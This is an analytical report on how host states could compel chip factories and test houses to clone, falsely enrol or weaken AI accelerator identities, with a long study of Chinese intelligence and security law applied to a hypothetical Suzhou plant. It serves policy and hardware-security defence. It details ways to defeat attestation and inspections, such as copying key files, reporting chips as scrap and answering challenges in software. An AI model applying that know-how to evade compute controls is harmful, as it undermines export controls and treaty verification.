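# Government compulsion of chip factories and test plants to forge AI chip identities

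## How AI chips get their identities and what a compelled site could forge

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large neural networks. Accelerators can carry a cryptographic identity, which consists of a secret number inside the chip and a signed statement about that number. This identity lets someone check over a network which chip they are communicating with. Factories and test plants set up some or all of it. Each plant must obey the lawful orders of its host state, the state where it is located. In principle, those orders could include copying chip identities, inventing new ones or falsifying the records of what the plant produced.

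There is no known public case of a state ordering a chip test plant to forge chip identities. Whether a state can legally give such an order varies by country. Whether the plant could carry it out depends mostly on how the chip's designer chose to make the keys.

Interest in chip identities comes largely from export controls and proposals for AI treaties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that United States controls on advanced AI chips depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to catch diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Some of the treaty proposals that Ansari surveys would fill this gap with chip registries and with licences that a chip needs to keep computing. Such registries and licences are of little use unless an outsider can tell one chip from another.

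### Device keys, certificates and attestation

A chip's identity rests on a pair of mathematically linked numbers: a device key, which is secret and unique to that chip, and a public key, which can be shared with anyone. The chip can use its device key to compute a signature over any message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot feasibly work out the device key. The chip's designer usually signs a short statement, the device certificate, that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes the ordinary sequence, in which a random number generator makes a private key for each device, a certification authority signs the matching public key, and the factory writes the certificate into one-time-programmable memory, which typically consists of tiny fuses that cannot be restored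 once blown.

Attestation is the chip's signed answer to a challenge. A verifier, who might be a customer, a cloud operator or an inspector, sends a fresh random number *r*. The chip returns

s = Sign(device key, r ‖ m)

where *m* is a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running and ‖ means "joined to". The verifier checks that *s* matches the public key in the certificate, that the certificate carries the designer's signature, and that the designer has not since revoked it. Because *r* is new each time, a recording of an old answer is useless.

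A valid answer to this check shows only that whatever computed it held the device key and that the designer once accepted the matching public key. The check does not examine the physical chip, so two kinds of forgery are possible. A clone is a second device or program that holds a copy of a real chip's device key. False enrolment means getting a valid certificate for a key that does not belong to a genuine, counted chip. The difference affects detection because a clone reuses an existing identity and leaves the number of certificates unchanged, while a false enrolment adds a certificate. A plant could also weaken keys so that someone can guess them later, or falsify production records, for instance by reporting a working chip as scrap.

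### Why a state might want forged identities

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to keep 10,000 declared accelerators in a known data centre, and an inspector challenges all of them over the network every week. A state with copies of 2,000 of the device keys could move those 2,000 chips to a secret site and run a program on an ordinary server that answers the challenges in their place. Falsified records would also help the state hide chips, because a chip that the plant reported as scrap never gets onto the inspector's list. False enrolments would not help much, since the inspector challenges only chips already on the list. An inspector who also walks through the building, or demands a computation too heavy for an ordinary server, has a good chance of detecting the cloned identities but not the unlisted chips.

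Forged identities could also pass off diverted chips as lawful ones. This has become more plausible now that some restricted accelerators can enter China legally. AMD began shipping its MI308 accelerator to certain China-based customers under United States licences in late 2025. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the United States government granted a licence in February 2026 for small amounts of the H200 to go to specific China-based customers after an inspection on American soil. An H200 in a Chinese data centre is therefore not proof of smuggling by itself, so an inspector would have to check its identity, which a smuggler would want to match a licensed chip's. Putting a new key into a finished chip is hard because fuses that hold secrets normally lock permanently. A smuggler would more likely use a program that intercepts the challenge and answers with a borrowed key,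 which works only if nothing ties the signature to the work the chip actually does.

The remaining purpose of forgery is to impersonate a genuine accelerator. A company may send model weights or medical data only to an accelerator that attests to being genuine and running approved firmware. A program with a forged identity can pass this check, receive the decryption key and read what the company sends. This takes only one forged identity, so detection methods that rely on counting would probably miss it.

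### From wafer to final test

A foundry prints other companies' chips in rows on silicon wafers. At wafer sort, probes touch each chip, called a die at this stage, to find the ones that don't work. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and mounts the working dies, usually beside stacks of memory if they are for AI accelerators. The packaged part then goes through final test. Contractors known as test houses, or OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), do much of the packaging and testing. Other contractors build the finished parts into boards and servers.

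Provisioning, the set of steps that gives a chip its device key and certificate, happens in the middle of all this. Two open designs show how. Caliptra is a security block that chip designers can build into a larger processor, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the order of work:

1. The chip starts in a raw state with every fuse at zero. Test equipment connects through the debug port and moves the chip to a test-unlocked state for wafer sort.
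2. The equipment writes password-like tokens into fuses. These tokens later open the next states.
3. In the manufacturing state the equipment writes the fingerprints of the keys that check firmware, and triggers the programming of a unique device secret, from which the chip derives its device key.
4. The chip produces a request for a certificate and attaches an authentication tag. The equipment carries both to a hardware security module, a hardened box that holds a signing key and uses it without revealing it. The module checks the tag and signs.
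5. The chip moves to a production state and the debug ports close. It can never go back, because fuses record each state.

The guide places the whole sequence at final test, though manufacturers may choose another stage. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, divides it between two stages. According to OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, chips receive identifiers and unlock tokens at wafer sort, and the wafers are then shipped locked. The chips get their device keys, and so their identities, at the test house during package test. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra as the basis for a processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip, so these designs matter for treaty proposals even where current accelerators use something else.

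### Where today's accelerators pass through these steps

Neither of the two large American designers of AI accelerators makes its own chips. NVIDIA uses foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung to make its wafers, and a technique called CoWoS to package processors. Third parties outside the United States manufacture, assemble, test and package its wafers. NVIDIA describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America. It names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its contractors for final products. The plant that matters most here is the one that runs the final test on the bare accelerator. These names don't identify it, because final products in the data-centre business are typically modules, subsystems or whole racks.

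AMD says in its annual report for 2025 that other companies do nearly all the assembly and final testing of its products, at plants in China, Malaysia and Taiwan. TSMC makes all the wafers for AMD's graphics processors at the 7-nanometre generation or smaller, including its current accelerators. Either the foundry or the test house may do the wafer sort. Siliconware Precision Industries and King Yuan Electronics do some of the packaging and testing, but most of it goes to two joint ventures with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. One of the joint-venture plants is in Penang, Malaysia, so its host state differs from its parent state, where the company that owns the plant is based, and either state might try to exert pressure.

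The two companies' reports show who has the chips, and under which governments, around the time the chips normally get their identities. The reports list plants but do not show which ones write keys. AMD's figures also cover everything it sells, including game-console processors, and do not place its Instinct accelerators at any particular plant.

### Three provisioning designs

The simplest design injects keys from a file. Someone generates device keys in bulk and obtains certificates for them, and the test equipment writes one key and its certificate into each chip. In a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, Richardson (2026) explains that this makes the randomness easier to assure and that production never has to wait for the certification authority, because the certificates are ready in advance. But the method exposes the private keys to the manufacturing infrastructure, which Richardson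 notes makes the plant a more valuable target. Encrypting a key on its way into the chip is awkward because a blank chip usually has nothing to decrypt it with. Richardson also describes a variant in which a chip supplier installs a secret seed, from which the device key is derived, and keeps a copy of the seed. For a site under orders, the two designs are much the same, because whoever holds the list of seeds can compute the keys.

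A compelled site that works from such a file can clone any chip just by copying its line. If the file contains spare entries to cover breakage, the site can also report some as spoiled and use them as fresh identities, a form of false enrolment. It has little reason to weaken keys that it can already read. OpenTitan has a stricter form of injection. A local server with a hardware security module generates the secrets and encrypts them to a temporary key that the chip has just made. The test equipment relays only encrypted data, but the server that generates the secrets is still on the factory floor.

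Chips can also generate their own keys, using a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. If test and debug ports can still reach the key after the chip generates it, the test equipment can read it out. The plant starts with no list of these keys, but it can build one by adding a read-out step to its test program. It can then clone chips as freely as a plant that has a file of keys. If nothing authenticates requests to the signing module, the plant can also submit a public key it generated itself.

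Designers know about this problem. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes hardware that blocks writes to certain root secrets while the debug and test functions are on. Those functions are off in the production state, where provisioning takes place. Caliptra's arrangement is more complicated. In its manufacturing state, where the device secret goes in, the ports into the processor cores are closed. But that state also has a debug-unlocked version in which those ports are open, and the test equipment itself writes the unlock token at wafer sort. The CHIPS Alliance guide lists which ports open but not what they can reach, so it isn't evidence that a test house can read keys out of a Caliptra chip. It does show that a chip's security can depend heavily on a few fuse settings and on who knows the tokens.

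With sealed keys, the ports close before the key exists and the key never leaves the chip. In OpenTitan's version the test equipment loads provisioning software, and the chip checks the signature on it against keys fixed in its read-only memory. The chip then generates its secrets, stores them and exports only the public key and its device identifier, along with

tag = MAC(k, data)

where MAC is a keyed checksum and *k* is a secret that the chip shares with the signing machine. The signing machine recomputes the tag and issues a certificate only if the two match.

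A test house cannot clone the identity of a chip that generates its own keys, but it could generate a key pair on an office computer and present the public half as though a chip had produced it. Richardson makes the general point that on-device generation shifts the concern from secrecy to integrity, meaning whether the public key that reaches the authority came from the chip with that serial number. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a direct case in which an untrusted test facility snoops on a new chip's identifier during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The paper's design, CITADEL, addresses this partly by keeping the chip physically inside a hardware security module while its secrets are recorded.

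In OpenTitan's flow, the shared secret *k* prevents the office-computer trick. OpenTitan leaves the details of this authentication out of the public specification but states that it assumes the foundry does not collude with the test house. Presumably this is because something used to derive *k* has to be in the chip before final test, where a foundry might learn it. The assumption is plausible for two companies guarding their reputations, but much weaker where one state hosts both and can order them to cooperate. AMD's risk disclosures mention foundries, manufacturing facilities and subcontractors that are all based in Taiwan. The obvious remedy is to split the steps between countries, though this would complicate logistics.

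The other way around a seal is to weaken the keys. Richardson warns that a device's random number generator may be impossible to verify, and cites a failure that researchers discovered by surveying public keys and then used to attack the private ones. Suppose a sabotaged generator leaves only 40 bits of unpredictability in a key that should have 256. There are then 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Someone who knows the flaw can compute the public key for each one and compare it with published certificates. At a million candidates a second, one machine finishes in about 13 days, and that single search covers every chip of that model.

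The designer would have trouble noticing the sabotage. Among *n* chips drawing from *N* possible keys, the expected number of matching pairs is roughly *n*²/2*N*. For 100,000 chips and 2⁴⁰ keys, that is about 0.005, so a search for duplicates would almost certainly find none. With 2³² keys, it rises to about 1.2, and a search could reveal the sabotage. A test house would struggle to do this to OpenTitan, because the chip runs only signed provisioning software. A foundry could do it more easily because it fabricates the noise circuit, but it would have to alter the design without the designer finding out.

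### A site that tests 100,000 chips

Suppose a test house receives 100,000 chips. It gives each one a key and a certificate before the remaining tests, which 97,000 pass and 3,000 fail. The host state orders the test house to produce 2,000 extra identities that verifiers will accept and that the state can use wherever it likes. The figures are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

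When keys are injected, the site can forge 2,000 identities in minutes by copying 2,000 lines of the key file. Copying all 100,000 would be no harder. The designer still sees 97,000 good chips, 3,000 rejects and the number of certificates it expected. A clone can be detected only if someone compares records and finds, for example, the same chip identity in use at two data centres at once. The site can reduce that risk by copying the keys of rejected chips, because the originals will never be in use.

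If the site can read the keys, it can make the same 2,000 clones and the totals will still add up, but it has to copy the keys while the chips are on its equipment. If the order arrives a month after the lot has shipped, the site has no keys to hand over unless it was already logging them, whereas an injection file may still be in an archive. Copying keys also leaves a little more evidence, such as an altered test program, a slightly longer test time or an unexpected output file. A designer who controls the test program remotely might notice these signs, but one who relies on summary reports would not.

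If the keys are sealed, the site cannot clone chips and can only divert the ones in its custody. Many of the 3,000 rejects will have failed because of faults elsewhere in the processor and will still have a working security block, with a genuine key and a valid certificate. The site can report 2,000 of these as destroyed and hand them to the state, which can plug them in as devices that only answer challenges. Caliptra has a scrap state that erases the secrets held in fuses, and any chip can enter it without a token, but someone at the plant has to carry out the step. The designer's best protection is to revoke the certificate of every chip reported as scrap, which would stop all 2,000 identities from working.

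If the site can also forge the authentication tag, perhaps with the foundry's help, it can enrol 2,000 keys that exist only in software. If it simply adds these to the real keys, there will be 102,000 certificates for 100,000 chips. OpenTitan's cloud service can send the signing machine a list of identifiers collected at wafer sort, so a designer could have the machine refuse any chip not on the list. A more careful site would enrol its false keys under the identifiers of failed chips so that the total balances. Revoking the certificates of scrapped chips again defeats this scheme.

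| Design | What the site can deliver | What the designer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Injected keys | 2,000 clones, or as many as 100,000 | Correct totals; perhaps duplicate answers later on |
| Readable keys | 2,000 clones, if the order arrives before the chips leave | Correct totals; perhaps an altered test program or longer test times |
| Sealed keys, test house alone | Up to 3,000 reject chips with live identities, and no copies | Rejects whose destruction it cannot confirm |
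| Sealed keys, with a forged tag | 2,000 false enrolments held in software | 2,000 surplus certificates, or certificates issued to scrap |

A site that can read the keys can clone a chip without creating a discrepancy in the designer's records. When the keys are sealed, most of the forgeries that remain possible leave a certificate with no matching shipped chip. The designer can detect these by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips shipped, provided that the counts do not all come from the site under orders. This check does not catch weak keys, because they leave no extra certificate.

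### Four kinds of state power

What a state can obtain under a given law also depends on the chip's design. A disclosure power obliges a company to hand over what it already has. That is enough to obtain injected keys, because the file that holds them is a business record like any other and a state can demand it with an ordinary production order. At a plant that handles sealed keys, the same order would produce public keys, device identifiers and test results, none of which lets anyone impersonate a chip.

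To get further, the state needs compelled assistance, a legal duty to do something for the state and not merely to hand something over. Examples include adding a read-out step to a test program, submitting a false public key and holding back rejects. A law that clearly covers reading out a key, which resembles the technical help that some statutes describe, may not cover active deception, such as telling a customer that a chip was destroyed when it was not.

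Through seizure or emergency control, the state takes over the plant, its equipment or its management without needing the company's cooperation, and gains physical possession of the signing machine. A good hardware security module does not release its signing key, but it keeps signing for whoever operates it, as long as the requests pass its checks. OpenTitan's server has to tolerate unreliable network connections and store messages until they can be sent, so a short silence from the plant need not look suspicious. But seizures are hard to hide, and a designer who learns of one can revoke every certificate issued since.

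That is why secrecy matters so much to the other three. A secrecy duty forbids the company to tell customers or the public that it has received an order. A test house that was free to speak could warn the designer, who would revoke the affected certificates or move the work elsewhere. Under a secrecy duty, the test house has to keep sending the same compliance statements as before, so they no longer help the designer tell whether an order exists.

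## China's intelligence and security laws applied to a mainland test house

A hypothetical test house in Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, runs the final test on accelerators for an American designer. The company and its managers are Chinese. The older of the two products it tests uses injected keys, and the plant keeps the key file on a server for a year after shipment in case a batch comes back. Chips of the newer product generate sealed keys, and a signing machine on the factory floor issues their certificates. However, the designer left out the authentication tag, so the machine signs any public key the test equipment sends it.

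Two officers from the city's bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, come to the plant and ask for a copy of the key file. They also ask the plant to run an extra enrolment on the newer line, using 500 public keys they have brought and the identifiers of 500 chips that failed. The plant must not tell its customer about either request.

The plant and the visit are invented. Chinese statutes would give the officers a firm basis for taking the file and demanding silence, but a much vaguer one for ordering the enrolment.

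### The duties in the National Intelligence Law

The statute that matters most here is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which China's legislature amended in 2018. Six of its articles bear on the plant:

- **Article 7** obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets of that work that they learn.
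- **Article 11** directs the intelligence agencies to collect information about acts that endanger China's security and interests, where foreign bodies or individuals carry out, direct or fund the acts, or domestic ones collude with them.
- **Article 14** lets the agencies require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".
- **Article 16** lets officers with the right approval and papers enter restricted places, question people, and inspect or take files, materials and articles.
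- **Article 17** lets them use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment there if necessary. They must afterwards return what they took and pay for any loss.
- **Article 28** punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work with workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and with criminal prosecution if the act amounts to a crime.

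Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law is mainly a disclosure power, Article 14 is a power to compel assistance, and Article 17 comes close to a power of seizure. Tanner (*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017) points out that the law defines neither "intelligence" nor "intelligence work". Article 2 ties intelligence work to a list of interests that includes economic and social development, so it is hard to name a subject that clearly falls outside its scope.

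### Taking the key file

Article 16 already covers files and materials, so the officers hardly need to stretch the law to copy the key file. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) is more explicit. Its Article 26 lets state security officers consult and acquire "documents, data, materials and articles", and requires the organisations concerned to cooperate. The officers need approval from the head of a state security organ at or above the level of a city divided into districts, but the article does not require a judge's approval. Suzhou is such a city, so the officers' own chief can approve the request.

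Under China's Counterespionage Law, officers may take material only while carrying out a counterespionage assignment and only within its scope. Article 11 allows them to use the information only for counterespionage work and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. Copying device keys to impersonate accelerators would break these rules, but the plant cannot know what the keys are for. The officers could plausibly tell the manager that they need the keys because they suspect a foreign agency of tampering with chips bound for Chinese data centres. Under Article 32, anyone they ask for evidence in an espionage investigation "may not refuse".

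A possible defence lies in Article 31 of the Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, which forbids cryptography regulators and other relevant departments from making commercial cryptography businesses hand over source code and other proprietary information about their cryptography. The plant's lawyer could argue that this covers device keys. The argument is weak, and the article would probably do more to protect a designer's code from a regulator than a customer's keys from intelligence officers. The ban appears among rules for routine supervision of the cryptography trade, its only example is source code, and a contractor that only loads keys may not count as a cryptography business.

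None of this helps the officers with the newer product, whose keys never leave the chips. For that they need the plant to act.

### Ordering the extra enrolment

None of these statutes mentions forging an identity or certifying a false key, so the officers would have to rely on general duties to help, such as Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law. Under Article 77 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), in DigiChina's English translation, organisations must also provide "convenient conditions or other kinds of assistance" for national security work, and necessary support to security, police and military bodies. Article 79 adds that companies must cooperate when departments adopt security measures.

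Article 30 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) comes closest to a technical-assistance power. The current version, in effect since January 2026, requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and state security organs that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. A plant that runs its own network probably counts as an operator, because the law's definition includes network owners and managers. Presenting 500 keys to a signing machine is technical work that the plant's engineers could do in an afternoon.

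How well these duties fit depends on why the state wants the identities. If it wants to impersonate a genuine accelerator and read a foreign company's model weights, the enrolment would help to collect information. That is ordinary intelligence work, which Article 10 of the Intelligence Law lets the agencies do at home and abroad. However, Article 11 describes information about foreign conduct that endangers China, and a company's model weights do not obviously qualify. If the state wants to hide chips from a treaty inspector or pass off smuggled chips as licensed ones, it is not collecting information. The officers would then do better to cite the National Security Law, which defines national security to include economic development and "other major State interests".

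The plant has some legal arguments against compulsion. Articles 7 and 14 tie the duty to help to work done according to law, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or infringe a company's lawful interests. The Cybersecurity Law also bars providers of network products from installing malicious programs and requires them to tell users promptly about security flaws. A certificate for a chip that does not exist is not quite a malicious program, and the provider is probably the designer rather than the plant. Still, a lawyer could argue from these rules that Chinese law does not in general authorise a company to deceive its customers about security. But the plant would struggle to find anyone with the power to accept that argument over the agency's objection.

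The officers may not need the company to act. Article 17 allows them to set up their own equipment on requisitioned premises, so they could connect a laptop to the signing machine and present the keys themselves. This reading is open to dispute, because the article's list of things they may requisition does not clearly include industrial machinery. Article 12 also lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust work to them. An engineer who runs the signing station and agrees to help could do the enrolment on a night shift. The company would then have received no order, and its managers could truthfully tell the customer so.

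State security officers could also weaken the designer's checks without forging anything. Article 25 of the Counterespionage Law lets them examine a company's electronic equipment, programs and tools. If they find a danger to national security, they must order the company to correct it, and they may seal or seize the equipment if it refuses. Suppose the American designer controls the test program over a remote link, which is one of the few ways it could notice a changed program. An officer could easily describe a foreign link into Chinese production equipment as a danger and order the plant to cut it. That order would look like normal security work, and it would fit the text of Article 25 better than a forgery order would fit any of the duties to assist.

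### Keeping the customer in the dark

Several laws require the plant to keep secrets. Article 7 of the Intelligence Law covers the secrets of intelligence work, Article 8 of the Counterespionage Law covers state secrets and the secrets of counterespionage work, and Article 77 of the National Security Law covers state secrets. Under Article 29 of the Intelligence Law, leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work carries penalties much like those for obstruction. None of these articles sets an end date for the duty or provides a procedure for asking permission to tell a customer.

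According to *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, recent revisions have made it harder to tell which information is secret. The 2023 Counterespionage Law protects documents and data related to national security and interests much as it protects state secrets, but does not define those interests. Lawmakers have also added a category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. A plant manager unsure whether the officers' visit is itself a secret would be wise to assume that it is.

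The articles forbid disclosure but do not explicitly require anyone to lie. In practice, that may not help the designer. If the designer asks in its quarterly questionnaire whether any government has requested access to key material, the test house breaks the law by truthfully answering "yes" and reveals the request by refusing to answer, so its only safe answer is a false "no".

### Refusing or suing

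A plant manager who wants to refuse can safely insist that officers follow the procedure in Article 31 of the Counterespionage Law. For measures such as taking data, it requires at least two officers, work certificates, legal papers and a signed record. Insisting on these could expose an impostor or an officer acting alone, but it does not stop a properly authorised request.

The legal risk of openly refusing is hard to judge from the text of the Intelligence Law. Article 28 punishes obstruction, but Tanner notes that the law neither defines the word nor distinguishes it from a mere failure to support, assist or cooperate. A court might treat a manager who only refuses to run an enrolment differently from one who blocks a door or destroys a file, but the risk of 15 days in detention might deter managers from refusing.

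Article 27 of the Intelligence Law lets any person or organisation report an agency that exceeds its powers. The authority that receives the report must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. Article 82 of the National Security Law gives a similar right. Neither article suspends the order during the investigation. Tanner says that a company may be limited to complaining to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the Intelligence Law has no procedure for staying an improper demand or filing a lawsuit. He contrasts this with the United States, where companies have gone to federal court over intelligence requests and the gag clauses attached to them.

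Practising lawyers have given much the same account. In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) quotes a partner at a Chinese law firm on what would happen if the telecoms company Huawei refused such a request: "China does not have such a litigation path." Yang found no public example of a company refusing, other than by leaving the country. Zhong Lun, the Chinese law firm that advised Huawei, replied that such cases are rare and that the lack of published precedent is therefore normal. This is a fair point, since secret orders would leave few public refusals even if refusals sometimes worked, but the Suzhou manager would still have no example to follow.

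If the plant suffers property losses because it helped, both the Intelligence Law and the National Security Law provide for compensation under state rules. It is unclear whether this would cover a lost American contract, and the plant would presumably have to claim it in secret.

### The argument over Article 7

Scholars and lawyers have argued since 2017 about whether Article 7 of the Intelligence Law obliges companies to take part in espionage. Tanner argues that it does, comparing the law with the 2014 version of the Counterespionage Law, which mainly required people to prevent and stop spying. The Intelligence Law repeatedly requires them to assist the state's intelligence work, which Tanner calls a shift from defence to offence. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University replied in the Financial Times that intelligence work must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive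 spying.

In 2024, Jeremy Daum, who writes for the legal translation site China Law Translate, argued in more detail against Tanner's reading. He thinks it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to require active participation in gathering or sharing information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, penalties apply only to obstruction, and the phrase "in accordance with law" may bring in limits from other statutes, such as the personal information law. The law never defines intelligence, so Daum takes Article 11, which focuses on harmful foreign conduct, as the best sign of what intelligence work is about. He accepts that none of this prevents the government from spying and that a direct request from the security services would still be hard to resist.

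The two readings lead to different results in Suzhou. Under Daum's, the authorities can still demand the key file, because Article 16 and the Counterespionage Law cover it without Article 7. The extra enrolment is active participation, which he doubts that Article 7 requires. Tanner's comparison shows that the law creates duties to help as well as defensive duties, but it doesn't establish that "assistance" includes deceiving a customer. On the text alone, Daum's reading of the enrolment seems more careful. It would give the plant a respectable argument for refusing, but the plant would still have no forum in which to make it.

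Huawei's lawyers considered whether the state can order a company to build a backdoor (a hidden way into a customer's system), a question close to that of enrolment. Yang describes the legal opinion Zhong Lun wrote for Huawei, which Huawei submitted to the American telecoms regulator in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor and that intelligence officers cannot compel a company to act against its legitimate interests. It later added that an order to carry out "malicious activities" would breach the privacy principle in China's constitution.

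The statutes do not mention backdoors or false certificates. But Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, told Yang that the argument about backdoors was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. On the protection of legitimate interests, Yang points to Yahoo, which supplied information about a Chinese journalist's emails. A court sentenced the journalist to ten years in prison in 2005.

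There are also reasons to doubt the opinion's independence. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. The firm's point about the legal text could still be correct. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, but that review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Other critics think the wording of the laws hardly matters. The American regulator, in FCC (2020), based its finding against Huawei partly on the cooperation laws and partly on the Chinese government's "general non-adherence to the law in any event". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from Canada's intelligence service, describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice, and Carlsson agrees that the duty to help rests more on power and custom than on any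 statute. If they are right, repealing Article 7 would make little difference to the Suzhou plant. This view is hard to test because it predicts cooperation whatever the statute contains. But it fits the lack of any known refusal, and a chip designer has little reason to assume it is wrong.

### Who owns the plant

The Intelligence Law may still apply if the American designer owns the plant. It covers "organisations" but does not define them. The May 2017 draft expressly named enterprises, but the final version dropped the word. Tanner treats this as a softening, though he doubts it will give foreign businesses much relief, since officers can approach their staff as individuals or citizens. Carlsson instead thinks the drafters used the word "organisations" alone to cover organisations of every kind. Her reading follows the word's ordinary meaning and is the safer one for a foreign owner to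 assume.

Carlsson concludes that the law covers everything that foreign companies have established in China but not their parent companies abroad. She relies partly on rules for the Counterespionage Law that count branches in China as foreign organisations. The designer's headquarters in California would have no legal duty to help the officers, and a signing key that never leaves headquarters would be out of their legal reach. A signing machine in Suzhou would be within their reach, as would the staff there. NCSC (2023), a notice from the American government's counterintelligence centre, warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms to assist intelligence efforts. Buying the plant would give the designer better control over procedures and hiring, but it would not remove the host state's power to compel the plant.

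It is harder to say whether the law applies to a Chinese company's operations abroad, so that officers in Suzhou could compel a second plant the Suzhou company owned in another country. Zhong Lun told Huawei that its subsidiaries and employees outside China were not subject to the Intelligence Law's territorial jurisdiction. In 2019 China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, said that China asks its companies to strictly obey local laws while abroad.

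The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached a different conclusion that year, finding that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to overseas subsidiaries of global Chinese companies. The firm worked from an English version of the law and the principles of public international law, and did not claim to interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. Its report is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese courts would rule, but better evidence that the law's wording sets no clear territorial limit.

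Carlsson suggests that whether the duties legally reach a foreign subsidiary may matter little in practice. A company's nationality normally follows its parent's seat, so the duties may extend to the whole group. In any case, a parent in China can instruct its subsidiary to cooperate, or replace the subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens, who owe the duty personally. On this account, the officers put their request to the parent in Suzhou, where nobody disputes their jurisdiction, and the parent uses its rights as an owner to make the subsidiary comply. The same could happen at AMD's joint-venture plant in Penang. If the plant's host state forbade the act, the managers there would have to choose which government to disobey, and Carlsson's account doesn't settle what would happen then.

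### Emergency control of production under Decree 834

In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added powers over the supply chain with Decree 834, an 18-article regulation on the security of industrial and supply chains. *中国『産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安全に関する国務院の規定』を公布* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade-security information, contains a full Japanese translation of the decree.

Law firms disagree about when the decree took effect. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* and Baker McKenzie's *China introduces new State Council decrees on supply chain security* give 31 March, while Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* and Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) give 7 April. The earlier date is better supported, because Article 18 puts the decree into force on the day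 of its promulgation, and Premier Li Qiang's order promulgating it, at the head of the text, is dated 31 March 2026. The government published the text on 7 April, which explains the later date.

Article 11 creates an emergency power for when events affect the supply chain of a key sector and endanger economic and social stability or national security. The State Council, or a department it authorises, may then direct emergency allocation, release reserves, and take measures over production, transport and supply. Organisations and individuals must cooperate, and officials must end the measures promptly once the situation has passed. As of late April 2026, the State Council had not named the key sectors, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* (2026). The list will probably include semiconductors.

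For the Suzhou plant, Article 11 would most naturally mean an order about goods. Officials could tell the plant to test chips for Chinese customers first, or to keep testing after the American designer told it to stop. China also has other ways to pressure a plant, such as the export ban it imposed on one during the dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Article 11 does not mention keys or certificates, and forging identities would not keep supplies moving.

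An order to keep producing could still affect identities indirectly. If the designer withdrew its support during the emergency, finished chips would need certificates from another source. The signing machine on the factory floor would keep issuing them for as long as it worked, and an official could reasonably argue that enrolment is part of production. The designer could revoke every certificate issued after the date of the order, which would protect verifiers but also disable any genuine chips from the same weeks, including those innocent customers had already bought.

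Article 12 may matter more in ordinary times. It requires companies and research institutions to keep their core technologies, and the related information systems and data, secure and controllable. Zhong Lun expects it to push multinational companies to keep more of their research and data management inside China. A test house that responded this way might move its key server and production records from the designer's cloud to a machine in Suzhou, where officers could access them under the older laws.

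### Auditing the plant and leaving it

The American designer might want to send an auditor to count the scrapped chips, compare the signing machine's logs with the designer's own records, and ask the engineers whether anyone had changed the test program. Article 13 of Decree 834 makes such an audit legally awkward, because it lets the authorities act against any person or organisation that gathers information about supply chains in China in breach of Chinese laws, regulations, departmental rules or, in CISTEC's fuller version, "relevant state provisions".

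The phrase "in breach of" limits Article 13. CMS and Debevoise read the article as restating existing prohibitions, so an audit that was lawful before the decree should still be lawful. Debevoise thinks the article is unlikely to cover due diligence and other requests for information about a transaction. CMS is less sure, because the article's scope is undefined and foreign companies' factory audits and questionnaires involve collecting supply-chain information. Zhong Lun describes the article as a ban on unauthorised audits and a direct response to the labour or environmental audits that foreign laws require.

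Enforcement so far has concerned politically sensitive subjects. Debevoise cites the Mintz Group, an American consultancy, which Chinese authorities raided in 2023 and fined $1.5 million under the Statistics Law, reportedly over research connected with Xinjiang. An audit of chip counts under a testing contract is very different, because the designer would be asking its own contractor about its own chips. Reading logs and weighing scrap are probably safe if the contract provides for them.

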